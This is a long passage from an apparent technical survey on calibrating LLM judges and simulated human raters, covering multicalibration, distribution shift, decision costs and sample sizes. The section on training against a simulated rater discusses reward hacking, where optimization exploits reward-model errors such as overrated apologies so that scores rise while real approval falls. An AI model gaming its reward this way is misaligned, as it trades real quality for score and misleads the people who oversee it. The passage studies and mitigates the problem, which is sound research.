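### How much ordinary calibration achieves

CaLLM beat Platt scaling in all 14 tests, but the margin varied a lot. Platt scaling reduced error by a median of about 57% for position, 21% for length and 37% for family, calculated from the results for each dataset. So ordinary calibration provides most of the improvement on position and family, and the search for groups matters mainly for length. On ArenaExpl, the raw judge's error was about 16% for all three biases, which suggests that the three tests were largely measuring the same general miscalibration. Platt scaling passed 9 of the 14 tests and raised accuracy by about 1.4 points.

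Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, had already questioned how much multicalibration adds. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five datasets of tables, two of text and two of images, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. For simple neural networks trained on tables, the correction did not improve calibration in the worst group. Platt scaling and similar methods sometimes did nearly as well as multicalibration, with far less computation and no settings to tune. Multicalibration was more useful for models that were poorly calibrated to begin with, and for large image and language models. (The largest had 90 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.)

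There is good reason to expect this. Correcting a systematic error in a group lowers the overall Brier score, as the last section showed, so a model that has already minimized that score or a similar loss should have few such errors left in groups it can distinguish. Correcting the model afterwards also requires setting aside ratings that could have been used for training.

CaLLM's results fit this account. Nobody had trained the judge's stated confidence on these human choices, so it was poorly calibrated, and Hansen and colleagues found that correction helps in such cases. But MCGrad had tens of thousands of choices to learn from, so it may have learned a good deal about what people prefer, apart from correcting the judge's biases. An ordinary classifier trained on the same embeddings, confidence scores and human choices might have gained just as much accuracy, but the experiments don't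 include that comparison.

The strongest answer to Hansen and colleagues comes from Meta, where Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with Platt scaling in live tests on 27 of the company's models. MCGrad did significantly better on 24. This shows that searching for groups can be worthwhile in practice, though probably with far more data than most studies of simulated raters have.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) address the same challenge theoretically in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*. They prove guarantees for methods like MCGrad that hold for every group on the list, whereas earlier theory for these methods covered only the average over groups. Their results don't show whether a given set of ratings is better used for correction or for training.

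A reasonable guess is that correction will help simulated raters most when a researcher only prompts a language model. It will probably help less after training on many human ratings, at least for groups the model can identify from its inputs.

### Biases that nobody named

CaLLM can correct biases that nobody has listed, but only if its inputs contain the right information. The paper proves a limit on the bias that remains in any group. For a single confidence band that covers all comparisons, it can be written in words as

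remaining bias ≤ (leftover miscalibration + unseen error × unseen membership + poor match × visible error) / the group's share of comparisons.

Leftover miscalibration is the amount that the correction's tolerance allows. Unseen error is the typical size of the part of the judge's error that the embeddings can't account for. Unseen membership measures how poorly the embeddings reveal which comparisons belong to the group. The last product covers what the embeddings do reveal, multiplying how poorly the correction's rules match the group by the systematic error those rules leave uncorrected.

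Because the limit multiplies these quantities, the correction can work without identifying the group. On PKU, the embeddings predicted the position groups no better than chance, yet the position error fell from 12.3% to 2.8%. This makes sense if the judge's error was similar in both groups. The limit is weaker for rare groups because it is divided by the group's share.

The paper also proves that no method can always remove the product of unseen error and unseen membership. Suppose people prefer the first answer 80% of the time in a group with 20% of the comparisons, and 42.5% of the time elsewhere. They then prefer it 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.425 = 50% of the time overall. If the embeddings contain nothing that distinguishes the comparisons, a judge that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated but off by 30 points in the group. The unseen error is 0.15 and the unseen membership is 0.4, so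 the limit on the judge's bias in the group is 0.15 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.3, which is exactly its bias there.

Including group membership in the correction makes both products zero. In the experiments, this lowered the error in all 14 tests and left no significant miscalibration in any of them. For length, the error fell by about 32% on average, and by 43% to 49% on the three largest datasets. The gains were small for family, where the embeddings already identified the groups with a median accuracy of 98%.

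Researchers can also look for useful groups in the model's reasoning. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) predicted whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. For computer security questions with a predicted confidence of 70% to 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct, so the predictor looked well calibrated. But these averages combined two opposite errors. The predictor was overconfident when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers (50.0% correct) and underconfident on the rest (90.6% correct).

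Adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks, compared with using topic groups alone. Fedorova and colleagues also prove that extra groups can help only if they carry information about the predictor's errors that the existing groups don't. The same approach might work for a simulated rater that reasons before rating, but they did not test it on predictions of human preferences.

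### Groups of answers and groups of raters

CaLLM defines its groups by features of the answers, not of the raters. This is a serious gap when testing whether a simulated rater represents different people well. Suppose half the raters are younger and half are older, and 80% of the younger raters and 40% of the older ones prefer the longer of two answers. A judge that predicts 60% is calibrated on comparisons of long and short answers, but it is off by 20 points for each age group. CaLLM can't correct this, because it gives the same prediction for a comparison whoever the rater is.

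None of the experiments in this section tests whether a simulated rater is multicalibrated over demographic groups of raters. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) used demographic groups of people who were the subjects of biographies written by a language model. They predicted whether each claim in a biography was true. Standard calibration worked well over the whole dataset but poorly in some groups, and methods that took the groups into account improved calibration. This supports checking calibration within groups, but it doesn't show how well a model predicts different raters' judgments, because the truth of a claim doesn't depend on who reads it.

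Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, comes closest by calibrating a reward model to individual raters. The data come from PRISM, in which about 1,500 people from many countries rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. People use such a scale differently, so Raj fits a line for each rater:

rating = slope × reward model's score + offset.

Fitting each line by least squares makes that rater's residuals average zero and leaves them uncorrelated with the predictions. This amounts to the intermediate condition of Gopalan and colleagues, between multiaccuracy and multicalibration, with every rater as a separate group. It holds exactly only on the ratings used for the fit, and a line based on a few ratings is unreliable. Raj therefore moves each rater's slope and offset toward the population's. The rater's own estimate gets the weight

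τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is how much raters truly vary and V is the noise in this rater's estimate. If the two are equal, the result lies halfway between the rater's estimate and the population's.

With one line for everybody, the typical error (root mean squared error) on new ratings by the same people was 25.5 points. Using a separate line for each person lowered it to 23.7, and moving those lines toward the population lowered it to 23.3, which is 8.6% below the shared line's error. Adjusting only the offsets lowered the error by 7.5%, so most of the improvement came from knowing who generally gives high or low ratings. The method also lowered the error by 9.7% on PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings.

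A line with a positive slope doesn't change the order of the answers, so accuracy at predicting which of two answers a rater prefers stayed at 68.3%. The method also made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. It moves people with few ratings furthest toward the population, and Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters when unusual views matter. It beats the shared line only once a person has given about five ratings, so it can't help simulate people who have given none.

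Raj also tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explained the differences in slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and the offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. This suggests that a test on demographic groups would miss most of the differences in how people use the scale. But two groups can have the same average slope and offset and still prefer different answers. Raj probably tested the attributes one at a time, in which case differences between combinations of attributes could also have canceled out, as they do for F in the running example.

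## What the guarantees cover and where they end

A simulated rater that passes a multicalibration test has matched the human ratings in one sample. Its users usually care about ratings that nobody has collected, from other people or about other items. Multicalibration provides some guarantees about those ratings, but each holds only under conditions that ordinary uses can violate.

### Averages for a new population

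Suppose a company has tested a simulated rater on one panel and wants to know what share of people in another country would call its chatbot's responses harmful. Let w(x) be how many times as often the rater-item pair x occurs in the new population as on the old panel. A covariate shift changes which raters or items occur, but not how a given rater rates a given item. Under such a shift,

average of y − f(x) in the new population = E[w(x)(y − f(x))] on the old panel.

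The right-hand side has the same form as the multicalibration check, with the weight w in place of group membership. If the test covered w, the average prediction is also right in the new population, up to the tolerance α. If the test covered only an approximate weight c(x), the error is at most

α + E[|w(x) − c(x)|],

because y − f(x) is never larger than 1 in size.

*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) compares multicalibration with propensity scoring, the standard method. In propensity scoring, a statistician models how two populations differ and reweights the old data to resemble the new, which requires a new model for every new population. Kim and colleagues proved that a single multicalibrated predictor does nearly as well as propensity scoring in all of them, as long as the tested weights can represent the shift. Multiaccuracy over those weights is enough for this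 result. The mixture guarantee for worst-group error only limits how large the error can get in a new population, whereas the multiaccuracy guarantee removes the bias in the average.

Whether F stays accurate when people are reweighted depends on which groups are on the list. F is right on average in the North, in the South, among younger people and among older people, so it stays right on average under any weight that adds a number for region to a number for age. For example, if younger southerners get a weight of 1, younger northerners and older southerners 2, and older northerners 3, the true share who say "harmful" is still 38%. If the 3 becomes a 4, so that living in the North and being older each double a person's weight, the true share is 39.5% but F still predicts 38%. On a panel of older northerners alone, the true share is 70%.

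Kim and colleagues tested the method on death rates over 15 years. They trained predictors on one US health survey and estimated the rates in another, which had a very different mix of people. The table gives some of the errors in percentage points. For the group estimates, propensity scoring used a separate model for each group.

| Group | True rate in the new survey (%) | Old survey's average | Propensity scoring | Ordinary predictor | Multicalibrated predictor |
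|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6 | 10.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Women | 16.5 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Ages 18 to 24 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Hispanic people | 10.2 | 8.2 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Ages 75 and over | 86.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

Multicalibration improved on the ordinary predictor in most groups, though not for the oldest people.

A harder test used survey data on whether people had voted in 2014, with artificial shifts of increasing strength. One version of the correction, which used decision trees to look for errors, did well when a decision tree had also generated the shift but made considerable errors when the shift followed a smooth formula. So a model that passes the test on one class of groups may still be inaccurate for a population that differs in another way.

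Ye and Li (2026) prove similar results under weaker assumptions in *Multicalibration Boosting*. Their results also depend on how well the learned rules can represent w. In their simulations, a random forest often had lower overall error than a linear model but could still have larger biases within groups. Choosing the model with the better average fit could therefore give worse estimates for a population in which those groups make up a larger share.

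### Counting with a language model

Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, apply the idea to estimating how common something is, such as the share of texts in some category. The standard approach takes a model's yes-or-no labels and corrects for its known error rates:

true share = (share labeled "yes" − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate).

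This assumes that the error rates are the same in every population. Linder and colleagues show that the assumption fails under covariate shift and that multicalibration is sufficient for an unbiased estimate.

The standard correction can fail badly, as the running example shows. On the original panel, C's yes-or-no labels have a false positive rate of 9.7% and a false negative rate of 63.2%. A new panel draws half its raters from the cells where 30% say "harmful" and half from the cells where 70% do. C labels half of the ratings "harmful", and the standard correction then estimates the true share at 148%. Averaging C's probabilities gives the correct share, 50%.

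In Linder and colleagues' simulation, the bias of the standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the bias of the multicalibrated estimate stayed near zero. Multicalibration also reduced bias substantially in two real applications, one that estimated employment in different US states from census survey data and one that used a language model to classify political texts from four countries. The second is closer to simulated ratings, but it concerns which category a text belongs to, not how different people would rate it. Linder and colleagues also stress that the human labels used for calibration should cover the main features on which the new populations may differ. A correction fitted in one country can't be expected to work in another if the labels used to fit it didn't include the kinds of text common there.

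### Decisions with different costs

People often use simulated ratings to make decisions, and they weigh mistakes differently. Suppose a platform must decide whether to hide a response from someone. It assigns a loss of 1 to hiding a response the person would have found acceptable, and a loss of k to showing one the person finds harmful. Hiding is then the better choice whenever the probability that the person finds the response harmful is above 1/(1 + k). A children's app might set k at 9 and hide anything above 10%, while a news site might set k at 1 and hide only what is above 50%.

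*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees that ordinary calibration already provides. "No surprises" means that the average loss is what the predictions imply, and "no regrets" means that no other way of using the predictions alone would lower it. If k is 1, a platform that relies on F shows the response to everyone, expects an average loss of 0.38, and gets exactly that. A platform that relies on C hides the response from older northerners and younger southerners and has an average loss of 0.30. Calibration protects users from misreading F's predictions, but those predictions are still uninformative.

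Multicalibration adds a comparison with decision rules that use other information. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) proves that if a predictor is multicalibrated on a class of simple rules, decisions based on it do nearly as well as the best rule in the class, or the best weighted sum of a few such rules. This holds for every convex loss function that doesn't change too abruptly, including squared error and the costs above. A predictor with this property is called an omnipredictor. Users can choose their loss function after the predictor is built and turn each prediction into a decision with a simple formula, without new data.

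The guarantee does not cover rules that apply a cutoff to a sum. F is multicalibrated on region and age separately, so no sum of a region score and an age score has an average loss below 0.38. But suppose the platform gives people one point for living in the North and one for being older, and hides the response from anyone with two points. This spares older northerners a response that 70% of them find harmful, and the average loss falls to 0.38 − 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.34. The guarantee can also fail when the loss is not convex. To get near-optimal decisions within every group, the list must include each group combined with each rule, which can make it very long.

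### Simulated ratings that pass for real ones

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) defines a guarantee based on whether tests can tell simulated ratings from real ones, rather than on averages or decisions. For each rater-item pair x, the simulated rating is drawn at random and is "harmful" with the predicted probability f(x). A test receives the pair, the prediction and either the real or the simulated rating, then outputs yes or no. The predictor is outcome-indistinguishable for a class of tests if each test outputs yes with nearly the same probability in both cases. If the class included every efficient computation, no efficient analysis of observed ratings could refute the model.

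Gopalan and Hu (2025) explain in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that multicalibration is the version of indistinguishability in which tests receive only the prediction, the rating and whether the pair belongs to a listed group. More demanding versions give the tests more information.

*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) gives a short argument for omniprediction, using tests that compare the losses of two decision rules. If the simulated ratings were real, no rule could have a lower average loss than the one based on the predicted probabilities. If the difference in loss between that rule and a competing one is nearly the same with real ratings, the competing rule can't do much better on those either.

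These definitions usually apply to one rating at a time, so a test based on them can miss errors in how a simulated survey respondent's ratings relate to each other. Suppose 30% of younger northerners object to both of two responses and the rest object to neither. C correctly predicts a 0.3 probability of objection to each response. But if we draw each simulated person's ratings independently from those predictions, only 9% will object to both, instead of 30%. Williams and colleagues' simulations had a similar weakness.

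### Missing groups and changing opinions

C is exactly right on average in all four cells, but it can still be very wrong about smaller groups inside them. If a tenth of the younger northerners all call the response harmful and about 22% of the others do, the cell's average is still 30% (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.3). C passes even though it is off by 70 percentage points for that tenth. The theorem in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* limits the bias in an unlisted group only as far as the correction's inputs reveal the group or the judge's errors. If the data don't record the trait these people share, no list can include them as a group.

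The results about new populations also assume that the same kind of person keeps rating the same kind of item in the same way. Suppose a scandal about chatbots makes younger northerners warier, so that 50% of them object instead of 30%. C is then off by 20 points, and no analysis of the old ratings would reveal it. An unrecorded trait can also make it look as if opinions have changed. If parents object more often and the new panel has more of them, ratings will seem to have changed within every cell unless the data include who has children.

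*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends multicalibration to changes in the ratings themselves by defining groups with the ratings as well as the features of raters and items. The list of groups has to include the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each rater-item pair together with its rating. A researcher therefore has to anticipate how opinions might change, which would normally require a new survey. The guarantee is also weaker than accuracy. It means that no adjustment based on the predictions alone would improve them much in the new population, and a model that predicts the average rating for everyone can satisfy that.

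### Two kinds of item in one cell

So far, everyone in a cell has had the same probability of saying "harmful". Now suppose the raters in each cell with a rate of 0.3 judge many responses, half of one kind and half of another. They call the first kind harmful 10% of the time and the second kind 50%. The average is still 0.3, so C remains exactly calibrated in all four cells.

But C can't rank the responses. A developer who uses C to pick the better of two random responses for younger northerners would do no better than chance, and 30% of people would object to the chosen ones. Someone who could tell the two kinds apart would pick the first kind whenever it was available, which would lower objections to 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 20%.

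A simulated rater that predicts 0.2 for the first kind and 0.6 for the second fails the calibration test because both predictions are 0.1 too high, but it always picks the right response. Its excess Brier score is 0.01, compared with 0.04 for C.

Repeated ratings of the same response would show C's weakness. Two younger northerners disagree 18% of the time on a response of the first kind and 50% on one of the second. The disagreement floor is half the average of these rates, or 0.17, and C's Brier score of 0.21 is above it. So worst-group excess error can reveal a problem that multicalibration on the same cells misses, provided that the floor is computed from people who rated the same item.

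The problem gets worse if the items change. Suppose a new version of the chatbot gives these raters only the second kind of response. C still predicts 0.3, but 50% of the raters object, so C is off by 20 points even though it passed the test exactly. The raters' views are the same as before, so this is a covariate shift. But the new weights are 2 for the second kind of response and 0 for the first, and no combination of region and age can approximate those weights. With the cells in their original proportions, Kim and colleagues' bound allows an error of up to 0.8 in the overall average, and the actual error is 0.16. The worst-group guarantee fails too, because C's Brier score in these cells rises from 0.21 to 0.29.

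Adding the two kinds of response to the list would solve both problems, but somebody has to notice the difference between them first.

### Errors in the human ratings

Both criteria compare predictions with recorded ratings. If those ratings are a poor measure of what people think, a model can pass only by reproducing the ratings' faults. Gopalan and Hu note that we never observe the true probabilities, only the labels.

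Suppose a fifth of the raters click at random. A true rate of 0.3 then appears in the ratings as 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34, and a multicalibrated model predicts 0.34. Or suppose that 70% of older northerners would object to a response, but only 50% of those who join online panels do. The model has to predict 0.5 to pass the test. More ratings from the same panel would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

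Some biases in the ratings reflect what raters really think. If many raters find a dialect rude, a faithful simulated rater will give texts in that dialect lower politeness ratings. A researcher who studies prejudice would want this, but a developer who uses the ratings to train an assistant probably would not. Worst-group accuracy and multicalibration can't be used to decide whether a simulated rater should reproduce such a bias, because both compare its output only with the human ratings.

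### Training against a simulated rater

In the example with two kinds of item, the chatbot happened to shift toward responses that C misjudges. Training an assistant to earn good scores from a simulated rater tends to cause such shifts, since a response can score well either because it is good or because the rater overvalues it.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward with the same error everywhere still ranks all responses correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring response does no harm, although a simulated rater with such an error would fail any calibration test. Errors are dangerous when they are linked to something that training can increase. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as a weighted sum of a response's true acceptability and a spurious feature that correlates with it in the training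 data. In its simple example, optimization lowers the true rate of acceptable responses, even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

Calibration does give some protection. In an idealized form of training, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use in some of their experiments, the assistant keeps its original responses but gives them new probabilities:

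new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × score).

For a given prompt, the change in a response's probability depends only on its score. If the simulated rater is exactly calibrated for every prompt, its predictions are right on average at each score, so they remain right on average after the change. The same holds for best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the best score.

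In practice, though, simulated raters are only approximately calibrated, and optimization favors extreme scores, where there are usually few human ratings to check against. Training can also lead an assistant to produce responses it almost never gave before. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a shift into regions where labels are scarce and the reward model has to extrapolate.

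A small error can then do a lot of damage. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. For an invented example, suppose 30% of people object to an assistant's ordinary responses, and the simulated rater predicts exactly that. One response in 1,000 contains an elaborate apology. The simulated rater predicts that 5% of people will object to these responses, but 70% do. The average error over all responses is 0.001 × 0.65 = 0.00065, and the excess Brier score is about 0.0004, so the simulated rater would pass almost any test.

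The table shows what happens if the assistant generates n responses and keeps the one with the lowest predicted share of objections.

| Responses generated (n) | Chance of choosing an apology | Predicted share who object | True share who object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 28% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 14% | 55% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 5% | 70% |

The predicted ratings keep rising while the real ratings fall. A tiny average error on the original responses therefore gives little assurance about a heavily optimized assistant.

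Experiments show the same general pattern. Aouad and colleagues recount a 2023 study in which Gao and colleagues found that true reward first rises and then falls as optimization against a learned reward continues. The "true" reward in that study came from a fixed model that stood in for human raters. *CriticHack* (2026) examines Robometer, a reward model that judges from images whether a robot has succeeded. Robometer separated successes from failures well overall, which hid a weakness on attempts in which the robot handled the wrong object. Optimizing against Robometer could raise the success rate and the rate of wrong-object failures together, so a rising success rate did not rule out a growing problem in one group of cases.

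*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes theoretical work in which true reward can also keep rising, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to the behavior that optimization favors.

### Stronger conditions and what they cost

One remedy would be to limit the error on every response the trained assistant could give. If every prediction is within ε of the true rate, the response with the best score is at most 2ε worse than the best one available, because the predictions can overrate the former by up to ε and underrate the latter by up to ε. But sampling can't confirm such a limit, because there are far too many possible responses and even a large sample can miss a rare kind.

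Developers can instead limit how far the assistant moves from its original behavior. If no response becomes more than B times as likely as before, the average error grows by at most a factor of B. Best-of-n meets this condition with B = n. In the apology example, choosing from 10 responses keeps the average error below 0.0065, while choosing from 1,000 allows an average error of up to 0.65.

The cost is a smaller improvement. In practice, developers usually limit an average measure of the change called the KL divergence, which is a looser restriction than a cap on every response. In Aouad and colleagues' theoretical model, the expected gain in true reward is at most

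σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the limit on the divergence, M is the number of human comparisons, σ is the spread in true quality, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is small, it limits the gain however many comparisons there are. If K is large, the comparisons become the limit, and further optimization risks exploiting errors. Their advice is to raise K only in line with the logarithm of M.

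The list of groups could also include the trained assistant's own responses. The simulated rater's predictions would then be right on average for that assistant, by the result on covariate shift. But these responses exist only after training, people have to rate them, and another round of training changes them again. The check also can't detect whether the simulated rater undervalues good responses that the assistant has learned not to give.

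A version that takes less work is to list features that training is likely to exploit, such as length, apologies and agreement with the user, but this helps only with problems someone has foreseen. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* tries to make the reward model adapt during training by giving it information about the assistant's changing internal states. This could help it detect that the responses have changed, but the internal states don't show how people would rate the new ones.

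Collecting fresh human ratings during training is the most direct remedy because it provides that information, but it gives up part of the savings that made simulated raters attractive. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows the divergence between predicted and true reward, but that each round helps less than the last.

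Aouad and colleagues measured how the benefit grows with the amount of feedback. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human raters, and they trained much smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Each small model then chose among up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted the data almost as well, and they have not yet tested the result with human preferences.

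The pairs to compare were chosen without looking at the reward, so ratings of the responses that training favors might be more useful. In the apology example, a random sample of 100 original responses has about a 10% chance of including an apology. But if 100 people each rated a response chosen from 5,000 candidates, about 70 would object, compared with the 5 that the simulated rater predicted. The people who rate these responses also need to come from every group on the list, since one group may like the apologies that another finds insincere.

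## How many human ratings each test needs

Suppose a researcher tests C, the simulated rater that gives each cell's true rate, on 500 people sampled in proportion to the population, with one rating each. About 50 of them are older northerners, 70% of whom would say "harmful". When a share p of a group says "harmful", the share in a sample of n people has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

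which is 0.13 for this cell. C could easily look ten points off although it is exactly right.

A margin of 0.05 requires about 323 older northerners. They make up a tenth of the population, so a proportional sample would need about 3,200 people. Recruiting 323 people in every cell takes only 1,292, and the researcher can restore the true proportions with weights when computing overall results. The overall results are then slightly less precise, with a margin of 0.029 compared with 0.025 for a proportional sample of the same size.

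Even with 323 raters, a test would miss a true gap of 0.05 about half the time, because the measured gap falls below the margin as often as above it. Detecting that gap 80% of the time takes about 660 raters. Large errors take far fewer raters to detect. For example, 20 would usually be enough to detect F's error of 0.32 in this cell.

### Several ratings from one person

These figures assume one rating per person. Researchers often ask each person to rate many items, and one person's ratings tend to differ from the prediction in the same direction. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard correction from survey research. If each person rates B items, and ρ is the correlation between two residuals from the same person, the variance grows by the design effect,

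1 + ρ(B − 1).

Suppose 50 older northerners rate 20 responses each. Treating the 1,000 ratings as independent gives a margin of 0.028. With ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so the ratings are equivalent to about 208 independent ones and the real margin is 0.062. Asking these people to rate more responses hardly helps. One person's ratings can never be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent ones, which is five here, so the margin for 50 people never falls below 0.057. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out the same 1/ρ ceiling for repeated judgments by language models.

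Asking a language model the same question again adds even less. In that paper's tests, ten judgments of the same item by one model were worth between one and two independent judgments.

Residuals for the same item are also correlated, because a simulated rater that is wrong about one person's reaction to an item tends to be wrong about other people's reactions too. If k people in a group rate each item and these residuals have correlation r, the design effect becomes 1 + ρ(B − 1) + r(k − 1). So it is better to spread the ratings over many people and many items.

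### The largest of many errors

Testing more groups also increases the largest gap that chance alone will produce. Suppose a perfect simulated rater predicts 0.3 in 20 separate groups, and 50 people in each group give one rating. The true gap is zero in every group, but the largest measured gap will be about 0.14, because it comes from the group whose ratings happened to fall furthest from the prediction. The table shows how this gap grows with the number of groups, with 50 ratings in each. The last column gives the margin needed to keep the chance of even one false alarm across all the groups to at most 5%.

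| Groups tested | Largest gap to expect by chance | Margin for all groups at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Worst-group error has the same bias. With 20 such groups, the highest measured Brier score would average about 0.26, even though the true score is 0.21 in every group. That is close to O's true score of 0.2725.

Experiments with known answers confirm this. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) invented peer-review and credit-risk cases in which they could calculate the true probability of every outcome. They estimated the multicalibration error of those probabilities, using about 50 groups and ten bands of predictions. The true error is zero, but the estimate was positive at every sample size they tried and shrank as the samples grew.

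The bias can also hide an improvement. Guy and colleagues recalibrated a model that predicted which Californian households own a tablet computer. Its overall calibration error fell from 0.057 to 0.004, but the largest error among up to 1,000 groups, some with as few as ten households, rose from 0.41 to 0.53.

The usual way to measure uncertainty is to resample the data many times (the bootstrap), but this does not fix the problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 100 groups of 50 people, with a true accuracy of 80% in every group, and measured how much accuracy varied between groups. In 1,000 runs, the 95% bootstrap interval never contained the true variance of zero, because resampling adds a second round of noise to the noise already in the data. Subtracting both rounds made the intervals reliable. On a real dataset for predicting income, one apparent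 difference between racial groups and between age groups was no longer statistically significant after this correction.

Their correction applies to the variance between groups, however, and doesn't remove the bias from the maximum.

### What it costs to avoid false alarms

The simplest remedy is to use wider intervals, as in the last column of the table. With 20 groups, each group then needs about 2.4 times as many ratings to keep the margin that a single group would have. This correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, because their errors tend to be positively correlated. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use resampling to set limits that hold for all the groups at once. They can adjust the limits to be useful for a much wider range of group sizes, but this loosens the limits for the largest groups.

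Another remedy is to find the bad group with one set of ratings and confirm it with another. With 1,000 ratings, a researcher could collect 25 in each of 20 groups, then collect the other 500 in the group that looks worst. The margin in that group would be 0.04, with no correction needed for the other 19, because chance errors in the first sample don't affect the second. But with 25 ratings per group, the researcher may pick the wrong group, and the second sample adds no information about the others.

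A researcher can also pool information across groups by moving each group's estimate toward the overall average, as Raj did for individual raters. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 for the true gaps between groups and 0.065 for the noise in each estimate. Each estimate then keeps about 37% of its distance from the average. If the average gap is zero, a measured gap of 0.14 becomes 0.05, which is sensible if it came from chance. But a real gap of 0.32 would shrink to about 0.12. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) accepts that this kind of model may be more accurate than the raw estimates, but argues that it doesn't allow the same statistical and ethical evaluation as a confidence interval. Pooling is probably best for deciding where to collect more ratings. It is risky for a pass-or-fail test because it hides the unusual groups the test should find.

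### Checking a list or searching for a bad group

A few hundred independent ratings per group are enough to check a fixed simulated rater's average gap in each of a short list of groups. A multicalibration check needs more because it also divides each group by predicted value. If the predictions for older northerners are spread evenly over ten bands, 323 ratings leave only about 32 per band, with a margin of about 0.16 in each.

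Searching a large class of groups takes more ratings, mainly because many of the groups are small. Ten yes-or-no facts about raters and items define 59,049 groups, as an earlier section showed. Covering all of them at once takes only about six times as many ratings per group as covering one, or roughly 2,000 for a margin of 0.05. But if the facts are evenly split and independent, a group defined by all ten contains only one rater-item pair in 1,024, so a random sample would need about two million ratings to include 2,000 from that group.

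Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, settle for a yes-or-no question: is the model off by more than a chosen tolerance for anyone? Their test for predictions that are too low works like this:

1. Use part of the data to train several models that predict the residual from the available features.
2. Sort the remaining cases by predicted residual, from highest to lowest.
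3. Go down the list, adding up the actual residuals beyond the tolerance and giving more weight to cases with a larger predicted residual. Record the highest total.
4. Simulate outcomes for a model that is off by exactly the tolerance everywhere, and see how often chance alone produces a total that high.

If a badly calibrated group exists and the trained models can detect it, its members gather near the top of the list and the total rises steeply. A second version of the test handles errors in both directions. Trying more models in step 1 has little downside. In Feng and colleagues' theory, adding data to the later steps improves the chance of detection faster than adding training data. By contrast, they say, methods that identify bad groups or repair the model typically need at least tens of thousands of observations. Their test assumes independent observations, so it would need adjustment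 for multiple ratings by the same person. If the test finds nothing, there may still be a badly calibrated group that it had too little data to detect.

### Learning a multicalibrated predictor

Building a multicalibrated predictor generally takes the most data. In 2026, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* showed that about 1/ε³ ratings are necessary and sufficient to reach a target error of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ordinary calibration takes about 1/ε² ratings, because a model can predict the overall average for everyone.

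*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) explains where the cube comes from, in the related setting where predictions arrive one at a time. Suppose the predictor rounds every true probability to one of m values. Rounding causes an error of up to about 1/m. With n ratings, each value gets about n/m of them, so the noise in each average is about √(m/n). Making both errors equal to ε requires m = 1/ε and n = m/ε² = 1/ε³. The hard part of the proof is showing that no cleverer strategy can reduce the number of ratings needed by making errors cancel.

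Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of ratings needed grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the target error, so halving the error takes eight times as many ratings. The value of 1/ε³ is 1,000 for an error of 0.1 and a million for an error of 0.01, but these are not sample sizes to plan with because they omit those factors. The theorem also weights each group's error by its share of the population, so errors in small groups count for little.

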